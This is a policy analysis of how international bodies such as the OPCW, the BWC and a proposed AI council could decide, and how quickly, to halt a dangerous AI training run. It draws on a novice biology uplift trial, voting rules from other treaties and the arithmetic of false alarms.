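The home state could fairly argue that the public version gives would-be attackers very little help. The accusing state could reply that safeguards fail. For example, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological weapons filters did not run on the platforms where contractors help train its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access and exchanged about 133 million messages and answers with the models. The company later searched these exchanges and found no clearly concerning misuse.

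A halt applies during training, before the final safeguards are in place, so it would make more sense to judge the model without them. But that would also produce more positive findings, which the home state would probably dispute.

### A trial with 153 novices

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give some people an AI model, withhold it from others, and compare how well the two groups do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind.

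Researchers had 153 people with very little laboratory experience work alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them.

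The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2 per cent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The difference was far from statistically significant.

However, the AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without it. The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group reached the step.

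Because so few people finished the core tasks, the researchers also pooled the results from all five tasks. They estimated that AI would make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The real effect could therefore be a moderate reduction, no change or more than a doubling. The researchers had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

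#### Why governments could disagree about it

If a council had to vote on these results, the home state would point out that slightly fewer people succeeded with AI than without it. Participants in both groups also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The accusing state would reply that the trial was too small to rule out a serious effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. By a standard calculation, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent would require about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as the trial had. The accuser could also cite the pooled analysis, which put the probability of at least some benefit at about 85 per cent.

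Both arguments are reasonable, and neither government would have to misrepresent the trial.

Asking experts to judge AI uplift might not help. Before the trial, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Their prediction for the AI group was about five times the actual rate.

The models are also out of date. OpenAI and Anthropic released new ones during the trial, but participants could use them only for the last few weeks. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable for estimating the worst that leading models could do. Models have improved a great deal since then, but we can't infer from that how much more they would help a novice at a laboratory bench.

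### Precaution and proof

Developers often act before they have proof. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger protections against weapons misuse because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make weapons. Anthropic called this "a precautionary decision". Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High capability without definitive evidence that it had reached that level.

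Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial used Claude Opus 4 and other models, and showed no significant improvement on the main measure. This doesn't mean Anthropic was wrong to decide that it could not exclude a danger, because the trial was too small to exclude one either.

Whether a body acts as a precaution or requires proof could decide an AI case. For example, a halt condition might apply to any model that at least doubles a novice's chance of success, and the pooled estimate might be the only evidence.

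| Standard in the agreement | Test | Result with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62 |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Is the whole interval above 2? | No, so training continues |
| Precaution | Does the interval include 2 or more? | Yes, so training stops |

A precautionary standard is faster because a council need not wait for a conclusive trial. But it would produce many more false alarms, and a state could never be sure of avoiding a halt because small trials leave wide uncertainty intervals. If states had agreed in 2025 to stop training whenever a developer could not rule out uplift for novices, they would have had to stop with Claude Opus 4.

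Developers' own classifications would also be a poor trigger. At present, a company that chooses a cautious classification has to add some security and annoys some customers. If that choice could also stop its training, the company would have a strong reason to wait for proof before reporting a danger.

Companies can still take their own precautions. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, until January 2027, to improve security and safety standards. Amodei said that no incident or specific concern had prompted the delay, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026). A company can decide this without convincing anyone that a threshold has been crossed, whereas a council would need a legal standard and enough votes to impose the same delay on an unwilling state.

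### Who holds the evidence?

The developer has the model, its test results and records of its use. In September 2026, for instance, Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). Other governments would find it hard to check such a claim, or to discover similar cases that a company had missed or not disclosed.

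Companies publish only part of what they know. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) leaves out commercial secrets, information that could help attackers and unfinished analyses. Leaving out information that could help attackers is the hardest of these to avoid. The best proof of dangerous uplift might be a conversation in which a model gives good advice on making a weapon, and it would be unwise to send that to 41 governments, since some of them might want the advice for themselves.

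Even the developer's records may be incomplete. The fault that turned off Anthropic's filters for contractors also stopped the company from recording what the filters would have caught. Anthropic overlooked the problem in its February 2026 risk report and rated the danger from its models as very low, which it later corrected to low. A council relying on the February report would have had wrong information, apparently because of an honest mistake.

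Models that a company never releases are harder still for outsiders to assess. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 and had not run the full set of tests required for a release. An agreement about training would have to cover such models, because they can be dangerous if someone steals them or an insider misuses them.

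#### Letting a few people see everything

A few trusted reviewers could examine the full evidence and give governments only their conclusions. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio has reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February report and called its review the first external one of its kind.

Such reviewers can disagree with the company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw unpublished material for its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that this risk was very low, though the claim was about AI doing research, not about weapons.

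But in both cases Anthropic chose to cooperate. For Mythos 5.1 it disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological risks, although it gave outsiders a version of the model to test for some other dangers. An AI agreement would have to give reviewers a right to see the evidence, and the home state would have to enforce that right against the company.

The OPCW has experience with this kind of arrangement, because the CWC has an annex on protecting confidential information and inspectors regularly visit commercial plants. But its Council would still have to vote on a conclusion without seeing all the evidence. Russia refused to accept the OPCW's findings on Syria even though investigators published much of their reasoning, and a government could more easily reject a secret assessment of an AI model.

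### What scientific advice can the OPCW get?

The OPCW has a Scientific Advisory Board of 25 experts, who do not represent their governments. The board advises the Director-General, who can pass its advice on to the Council.

In July 2024 the Director-General announced a temporary group on AI under the board. Its 15 members came from 14 countries and worked throughout 2025. They met three times in person and every two weeks online for most of the year, and heard 26 presentations. The group published its findings as the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in March 2026, about 20 months after the announcement.

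The group concluded that AI could reduce the time and expertise needed to design or modify toxic chemicals. It made 16 recommendations, most of them about how the OPCW could use AI in its own work, for example to process states' declarations, train inspectors and identify chemicals. It also advised the OPCW to keep monitoring AI and to draw up a list of signs of misuse, such as unusual patterns of questions on chemistry platforms.

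None of the group's recommendations would have the OPCW test general-purpose models for uplift. The group did advise the Secretariat to hire data scientists and software engineers, whom it would need for such work. Hiring them may have to wait because the Secretariat has been short of money.

The two countries with the leading AI developers both supported the group's technical study of the subject. The United States and the European Union helped pay for the work, and China hosted the group's second meeting in Shanghai. Both countries might be less cooperative if the experts were judging one of their own models.

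Twenty months is normal for a broad scientific review but would be far too slow for a dispute about a training run. The group recognised that no single study could remain sufficient for long, given the speed of change. Governments also seem to be planning on a scale of years. In November 2026 Britain told the Conference that AI might alter the risk of proliferation and urged members to prepare for substantial reform of verification at the 2028 Review Conference, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*.

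### What scientific advice can the BWC get?

The BWC has no scientific board yet, and the Review Conference could approve one in 2027 at the earliest.

Under the current plan, any state could join a large review group, while a smaller reporting committee would do the detailed work. The experts would act as individuals. According to CBW Events, delegates agreed in August 2026 that the review group should report to states every year and that the Review Conference should receive a five-year compilation. They also agreed that states could set up temporary groups on particular subjects.

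Delegates have not settled what should happen to an expert who hides a conflict of interest. This would matter in an AI case because many of the people best able to judge a model have worked for its developer or a competitor.

Outside organisations have tried to show how the mechanism could work. The InterAcademy Partnership's *BWC Scientific Advisory Body Proof of Concept* (2024) describes a trial version, and one of the project's background meetings dealt with AI. According to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, members of existing advisory bodies said at an event in August 2026 that recording dissenting views can be more useful than forcing experts to agree. That would be sensible for evidence on uplift, because a forced consensus would hide the uncertainty that governments need to know about. But speakers at the event agreed that the mechanism should remain strictly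 advisory.

An annual report could help states write a good halt condition, but it would almost always come too late to help them apply one.

#### The American proposal

In September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC, using an AI verification system that everyone could trust. The offer was surprising because the United States had rejected a verification protocol for the convention in 2001.

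There is little sign that the proposal has changed the negotiations. Guthrie does not mention it in his daily reports on the August 2026 session.

AI could help with some of the work. Researchers in Hamburg, for example, are developing a model to detect when someone has replaced an expected bacterial strain with another. Such a tool could show inspectors where to look, but states would still have to decide what to do about a warning that not all of them believed.

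The proposal would also use AI to check biological activity, whereas the test case requires people to check an AI model. The closest tool to this presented at the UNIDIR events was a RAND project that grades the risks of specialised AI tools for biology. It could flag dangerous capabilities early, but a general-purpose model would need different tests.

### The test case in a best case

This section assumes that states have already given both bodies authority over AI when the evaluator in the test case reports, that specialists can enter the developer's premises at once, and that they need two weeks to repeat the main tests.

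| Day | OPCW Council, 28 of 41 votes | BWC consultative meeting, consensus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Evaluator reports; a member requests an explanation | Evaluator reports; a party requests a meeting |
| 1 | Council forwards the request; specialists start work | Specialists start work |
| 7 | Home state prepares its answer | Informal meeting makes the arrangements |
| 11 | Home state answers | Home state answers |
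| 15 | Specialists report; Director-General calls a meeting | Specialists report; formal meeting opens |
| 17 | Sponsors circulate a draft | Delegates negotiate a text |
| 18 | Council votes | Meeting closes |

The Council's dates follow its existing notice periods and the time limits for requesting an explanation. The BWC's dates are more optimistic, because in both past cases the organisers used nearly all of the 60 days allowed. But nothing prevents them from moving faster.

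Both bodies could therefore finish in 18 days. But the BWC meeting would reach a finding only if the home state had changed its mind, and in that case it could have stopped the run itself. Consensus might still help a government that wanted international support before confronting a powerful company at home, but it would not help against a government that wanted the run to continue.

BWC states could also fall back on a vote under Rule 28, which would take until day 20. But it would be their first vote on a matter of substance, and it would come during an exceptionally tense dispute.

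Even the Council might not succeed. In two weeks, specialists could repeat benchmarks and ask experts to work with the model, but they could not run a trial like the one with 153 novices. Hong and colleagues concluded that strong benchmark results may overestimate how much a model helps people in a real laboratory. Members would have to vote on the less reliable evidence, and 14 abstentions would be enough to prevent a finding.

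### The test case at historical speed

The next table uses the pace of the Ltamenah investigation for the OPCW and of Russia's 2022 complaint for the BWC. It leaves out the 460 days before OPCW investigators had authority to name the attackers at Ltamenah, because the test case assumes states have already granted the necessary powers.

| Day | OPCW Council | BWC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Specialists receive an order to investigate | A party requests a meeting |
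| 28 | Investigation continues | Informal meeting |
| 58 | Investigation continues | Formal meeting opens |
| 72 | Investigation continues | Formal meeting closes without a finding |
| 126 | Investigation continues | UN Security Council declines to investigate |
| 651 | Specialists report | – |
| 743 | Council votes | – |

The BWC would finish much earlier, but without an answer.

The OPCW may need less than the 743 days for an AI case. A data centre is easier to reach than a war zone, and its records are already digital. The Council could also accept the evaluator's report without a new investigation, in which case it might decide as quickly as it did on Syria in 2016 (37 days) or 2020 (92 days).

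However, a powerful home state would have more allies than Syria had and could argue that nobody had proved anything. It could also slow the specialists by disputing what they were allowed to see.

### How fast do new models appear?

Anthropic published its system card for Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. It released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, 84 days later. It released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, after another 69 days (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2*, 2026). These are only two intervals from one developer, which released other models in between.

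| Route to a decision | Days | Compared with intervals of 69 and 84 days |
|---|---|---|
| Council, best case | 18 | Well before the next version |
| Council, from first draft to vote in 2016 | 37 | Before the next version |
| Council, from report to vote in 2020 | 92 | After the next version |
| Council, new investigation at the Ltamenah pace | 743 | After roughly nine to eleven versions |
| BWC, pace of the 2022 meeting | 72 | About when the next version appears, and without a finding |

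Release dates are an imperfect guide to when training happens. A new version may come from further work on an existing model, so a developer may start large training runs less often than it releases models. But most of a model's training ends some time before its release, and a company may use the model internally or never release it. A council that reached its decision just before the release date could therefore be too late to stop the training.

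Evidence can go out of date in the same way. Hong and colleagues published their paper 237 days after their trial began, which is long enough for Anthropic, at its recent pace, to release about three new model versions. If a council insisted on a full human trial before making a finding, the developer would probably finish training the model long before the results were available.

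## Which other decision rules could give a faster or firmer finding?

A finding on an AI halt condition would come fastest if technical experts could start a halt themselves and governments needed a large majority to end it. Agreements on nuclear tests, trade and chemical weapons already use parts of such a rule. But the rule would stop more harmless training runs than an ordinary vote would, and the United States and China might refuse to accept it.

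### How other agreements decide

The table compares rules from five agreements. The nuclear test ban treaty has two, one for starting an inspection and one for ending it early.

| Decision | Who decides | Majority | Deadline | If nobody decides | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start a test ban inspection | Council of 51 | 30 votes | 96 hours | No inspection | State must admit inspectors |
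| End a test ban inspection early | Council of 51 | 26 votes | 72 hours after a progress report | Inspection continues | Inspectors leave |
| Find a breach of nuclear safeguards | Atomic energy board of 35 | Majority present and voting | None | No finding | State must put matters right, but penalties are up to others |
| Reject a trade ruling | All members | Consensus | 60 days | Ruling takes effect, unless a party appeals | Binds the losing government |
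| Adjust limits on ozone-damaging chemicals | All parties | Two-thirds present and voting, with majorities of developing and other countries | None | Old limits stay | Binds all parties |
| Change the CWC's technical annexes | Council, then all members | No objection, or a Conference vote | 90 days to object | Change takes effect if the Council recommended it | Binds all members |

Article IV of the test ban treaty gives its Executive Council 96 hours to decide whether inspectors should visit the site of a suspected nuclear explosion. Approval requires 30 votes, about 59 per cent of the members, compared with 68 per cent in the OPCW's Council. In both councils, an abstention has the same effect as a no vote.

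Accusers need 30 votes to send inspectors in. The inspectors then send a progress report within 25 days of the approval and continue unless 26 members vote to stop them, so the accused state has to find the votes to end the inspection early.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not entered into force, according to the CTBTO's *Text of the Treaty*, so nobody has used these rules in a real dispute. An AI agreement could still copy the treaty's deadline for decisions. The OPCW's Executive Council has no deadline for ordinary proposals and took 92 days to vote on the Ltamenah report.

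### The votes on Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its 35-member Board of Governors decides most questions by a simple majority and ignores abstentions. On 12 June 2025 the Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find that Iran was not complying with its inspection agreement (UN Geneva, 2025).

Under the OPCW Council's rule, which requires two-thirds of all members, the finding would have needed 24 of the IAEA Board's 35 votes and would have failed. Two later decisions would also have failed. In June 2026 the Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to order Iran to account for its enriched uranium, according to ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA Board of Governors passes resolution ordering Iran disclosure* (2026). In September it voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council, one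 vote short of two-thirds of all members, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026).

The Board was slow to act on Iran even though it needed only a simple majority. The preamble to the June 2025 resolution, reproduced in IAEA (2025), lists five earlier resolutions on Iran's failure to cooperate, the first from June 2020. Reporting Iran to the Security Council took a separate resolution, according to The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*, and the Board adopted it 454 days after the finding.

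The Board found that Iran's failure to give "full and timely cooperation" over undeclared nuclear material was itself non-compliance, according to the text in the Deccan Herald (2025), so it did not have to prove that Iran was building a bomb. An AI agreement could likewise treat a refusal to let evaluators test a model as a halt condition. It is much easier to establish whether a company has let evaluators in than how much its model would help a novice.

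#### After the finding

Iran responded to the June 2025 finding by announcing a new enrichment facility "in a secure location", according to Michigan Public's *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility* (2025). The next day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States later joined. In November the Board passed a resolution urging Iran to resume full inspections. Iran then formally cancelled an agreement on how to resume them, as Davenport (2025) reports in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

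The vote may not have caused the bombing, since rumours of an Israeli attack were circulating before it. Iran argues that the strikes made it impossible to give inspectors safe access. But the IAEA knows less than it did before the finding. By September 2026 it could not verify what had happened to about 440 kg of uranium close to weapons grade. Sanctions were unlikely because Russia and China could veto them.

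A government whose AI developer had to stop training might also respond by shutting evaluators out. The agreement should therefore keep a halt in force as long as evaluators have no access.

### Rulings that the loser can't block

Before 1995, an international trade ruling took effect only if every government accepted it, including the one that had lost. The World Trade Organization (WTO) reversed this rule. Its members now adopt a panel's ruling within 60 days unless one of the parties appeals or all members, including the winner, agree to reject it.

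This made rulings much firmer, but it sped up only the last step. A panel is supposed to report within six months and often takes longer.

Opponents also stopped rulings by blocking the appointment of judges. WTO members appoint Appellate Body judges by consensus. The United States, which accused the judges of exceeding their powers, blocked new appointments, and by December 2019 only one judge was left of the three needed to hear a case. A losing government could then keep a ruling from taking effect by lodging an appeal that nobody could hear. Some members agreed to use arbitration among themselves instead, but the United States did not join them.

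An AI agreement could fail in the same way if every member had to approve the evaluators. A state could prevent all future halts by keeping the posts empty. Evaluators should stay in office until their replacements take over, and members should be able to choose replacements by vote.

### Keeping the condition up to date

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out ozone-depleting chemicals, lets its parties tighten limits on chemicals it already covers. If they can't reach consensus, they can adopt the change by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others voting. The new limits normally take effect six months after official notice and bind even the parties that voted no. In practice the parties have made these changes by consensus, although the possibility of a vote probably discourages them from holding out.

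An AI agreement might require a majority of the states that host leading developers and a majority of the other states. This would reassure the host states, but it would work badly if there were very few of them. With two hosts, each would have a veto, because a majority of two is both. With three, two could outvote the third.

Under the CWC's procedure for technical changes, silence counts as consent. The Director-General has 60 days to evaluate a proposal, the Council has 90 days to consider it, and members then have 90 days to object. A change that nobody opposes takes effect 180 days later, so the process can take 420 days even without a dispute. An objection sends the proposal to the Conference, which can vote on it. In November 2019, the Conference agreed by consensus to add the Salisbury nerve agents.

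Both procedures are far too slow to stop a training run, but states could use similar ones to keep the halt condition up to date. Anthropic reworded its own threshold for novel weapons in 2026, and a treaty's wording would go out of date too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) suggests borrowing the CWC's distinction between full amendments and technical changes.

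### What AI treaty drafts give to governments and to staff

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an early draft, proposed a ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP. States would review the limit at least once a year. They would also negotiate the creation of an agency that could adjust the limit, or lift it given compelling evidence that the agency could build human-level AI safely. Each state would have to test its ability to stop a dangerous run. But states would settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, so if a state disagreed, its developer could keep training during the negotiations.

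Article III of the draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would create a 15-seat council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each hold a seat, and the other ten members would be elected. No member would have a veto. If the council could not reach consensus on a change within 24 hours, a simple majority of those voting could decide. Ten members would be enough to hold a meeting, so six votes could carry a decision, or fewer if some members abstained.

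*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the new agency the power to pause a worrying training run but does not specify whether the agency's council or its technical staff would give the order.

The November 2025 draft from MIRI, by Scher and colleagues, is clearer about this but gives governments much stronger vetoes. Its council would initially have only two members, the United States and China, and could act only if both agreed. It divides the main powers as follows:

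| Decision | Technical staff | The United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Review the code and data | Each has an inspector on site who must approve in writing |
| Pausing a run | Can order a pause until they consider the run safe | Either can veto the order |
| Changing the compute limits urgently | Can do so at once, for 30 days | Both must agree to keep the change |
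| Inspecting a suspected secret site | Help organise the inspection | Both must approve it |

In the test case, technical staff could pause an American run immediately, but the United States could veto the pause on its own. China could have refused to let the run start, but the draft gives it no equally clear power to stop a run once it has begun. The United States could also block an inspection of a suspected American site, which under the CWC would require 31 Council votes.

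Scher and colleagues argue that this arrangement reflects geopolitical reality and that a small council makes the agreement more flexible. If the council cannot act, their draft relies partly on the threat of force. A state with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement could respond with sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes. The council would review the action afterwards.

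The draft sets short deadlines so that states will wait for a ruling before attacking. An accused state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days. But if the United States and China disagree about the answer, there will be no ruling.

### The test case under a reversed vote

MIRI's draft already contains a kind of reversed vote, but a single government can stop a technical order. The rule would be much stronger if stopping an order required a large majority.

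Suppose that an AI agreement has a 41-member council like the OPCW's and a permanent panel of specialists. When the independent evaluator reports that a model has reached the threshold, the panel has three days to check that the evidence meets an agreed standard. If it does, the developer's home state must stop the run. The process could then continue like this:

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The evaluator reports |
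| 3 | The panel accepts the report and training stops |
| 6 | The council can hold its first vote on lifting the halt |
| 17 | Specialists finish repeating the main tests |
| 20 | The council can vote again, with the new results |
| 33 | The halt ends unless the panel renews it |

In the best case under the Council's existing rules, the vote would come on day 18, and training would continue until then. Under this rule, training stops on day 3 and the investigation takes place during the halt, so the home state gains nothing by delaying the specialists.

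Reversing the vote also changes how governments' doubts affect the result. Suppose 18 council members believe the condition has been met, 10 believe it has not, and 13 abstain. If the council needs 28 votes to make a finding, the accusers are ten votes short and training continues. If it instead needs 28 votes to lift a halt, the home state's side is 18 votes short and the run stays paused, even though the governments' opinions are the same.

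When the council is evenly divided, the default outcome almost always stands. If each of the 41 members independently had a 50 per cent chance of voting yes, a proposal would reach the required 28 votes only about 1.4 per cent of the time. Training would therefore nearly always continue under the ordinary rule, and the halt would nearly always stay in place under the reversed one.

The United States and its NATO allies might have enough votes to block an ordinary finding, but lifting a halt would take twice as many votes.

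#### When should the halt end?

If a halt expires after 30 days unless 28 members extend it, the home state again needs only 14 members to withhold their support, and it can resume training when the 30 days are over. If the halt has no end date, 14 members can keep it in place after a false alarm for as long as they like.

As a compromise, the panel could be required to renew the halt every 30 days and give its reasons, with the number of votes needed to overturn it falling over time. Lifting the halt might take 31 votes in the first month, 28 in the second and 21 after that. The specialists would have time to repeat their tests but would have to keep persuading governments if they wanted a long halt.

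### False alarms and missed findings

Whether a reversed vote is worth having depends on how the cost of a needless halt compares with the cost of missing a dangerous run. Let *p* be the probability that the condition has really been met, *L* the loss if a dangerous run finishes, and *C* the cost of stopping a harmless one. Stopping is the better choice if:

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

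If a missed danger would do 20 times as much harm as a needless halt, a halt makes sense whenever the probability of danger is above 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. If the harms are equal, the probability should be above 50 per cent.

Governments will disagree about *L*, because nobody can reliably estimate the harm from a catastrophe that has not happened. They should find it easier to agree that *C* grows with the length of the halt. Anthropic's voluntary postponement suggests that a leading developer can survive a halt of a few weeks. A halt of a year would do far more damage and should require much better evidence.

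Even a fairly good test could produce mostly false alarms if dangerous runs are rare. Suppose 5 out of 100 runs meet the condition, and the test catches 90 per cent of those but also flags 10 per cent of the harmless ones. The next table shows the expected results if one evaluator can trigger a halt, and if two evaluators must agree, assuming their errors are independent.

| Expected result | One evaluator | Two evaluators |
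|---|---|---|
| Dangerous runs stopped, out of 5 | 4.5 | 4.05 |
| Harmless runs stopped, out of 95 | 9.5 | 0.95 |
| Share of halts that are needless | 68% | 19% |

Requiring a second team to confirm a finding removes nine-tenths of the false alarms, but it nearly doubles the number of dangerous runs that go undetected, from 0.5 to 0.95. That seems worthwhile unless a missed run is many times worse than a false alarm. In practice the reduction in false alarms would be smaller, because two teams using the same benchmarks would tend to make the same mistakes.

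Negotiators could also make the condition simpler to apply. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examines conditions under which states might later relax limits on AI, and finds that those that capture the danger accurately are generally harder to verify. The same applies to conditions for starting a halt. A fixed benchmark score would leave governments little to argue about, but it could stop many harmless training runs.

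### Who controls the evaluators?

The strongest objection to a reversed vote is that a few specialists could stop a company's most important project before any government had voted. A biased panel can do only limited harm under the ordinary rule, because it still has to convince 28 governments. Under the reversed rule, a rival state that influenced the panel could halt a competitor within three days.

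Companies would also try to influence the panel's finding. Finke expects businesses with a financial stake to try hard to meet a condition for relaxing the limits, regardless of the condition's purpose, and warns that others may spend money to keep the limits in place after they are no longer needed. A developer facing an automatic halt would have a similar reason to train its models to do well on the panel's tests without making them safer.

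Governments can pressure a technical body less visibly, through appointments and money. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would have to agree on the head of the technical body, and they would fund its entire regular budget. Either could weaken the body by refusing to approve a candidate or by not paying.

Some protections are fairly simple. Members could pay several years' costs in advance and appoint specialists for a single long term, so that no specialist had to please a government to keep a job. The agreement could also select the evaluators for each case by lot from an approved list. The home state should be able to object to a few names but not choose an evaluator, because an evaluator it chose could block every halt if two evaluators had to agree.

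### Would the United States and China join?

Both countries accepted a reversed vote when they joined the CWC. But a challenge inspection exposes a site to inspectors for only a few days, while an automatic halt would stop a major commercial project and perhaps a military one.

The leading country would have the most to lose. Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months. Seven 30-day halts that affected only American developers would use up nearly all of it. An American government would probably see the rule as a way for China to catch up, and might refuse to sign for that reason alone.

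A halt could apply to comparable runs in every member country at the same time, so that no member would fall behind because its own developer had triggered the alarm. MIRI's draft would already let the technical body pause a whole "class of training runs". But a false alarm would do more harm, because it would stop work in several countries.

Finke assumes that states could not switch off each other's AI chips and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. He argues that a state is more likely to break an agreement that leaves it too little control. A rule that looks firm in the treaty text could therefore fail the first time it led to a finding against a major power.

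The United States and China might accept a veto they could use only after 30 days. Either could then end a halt on its own, so the rule would not stop a government determined to continue training. But specialists would have time to repeat the main tests, and the government would have to use its veto openly, knowing the results.
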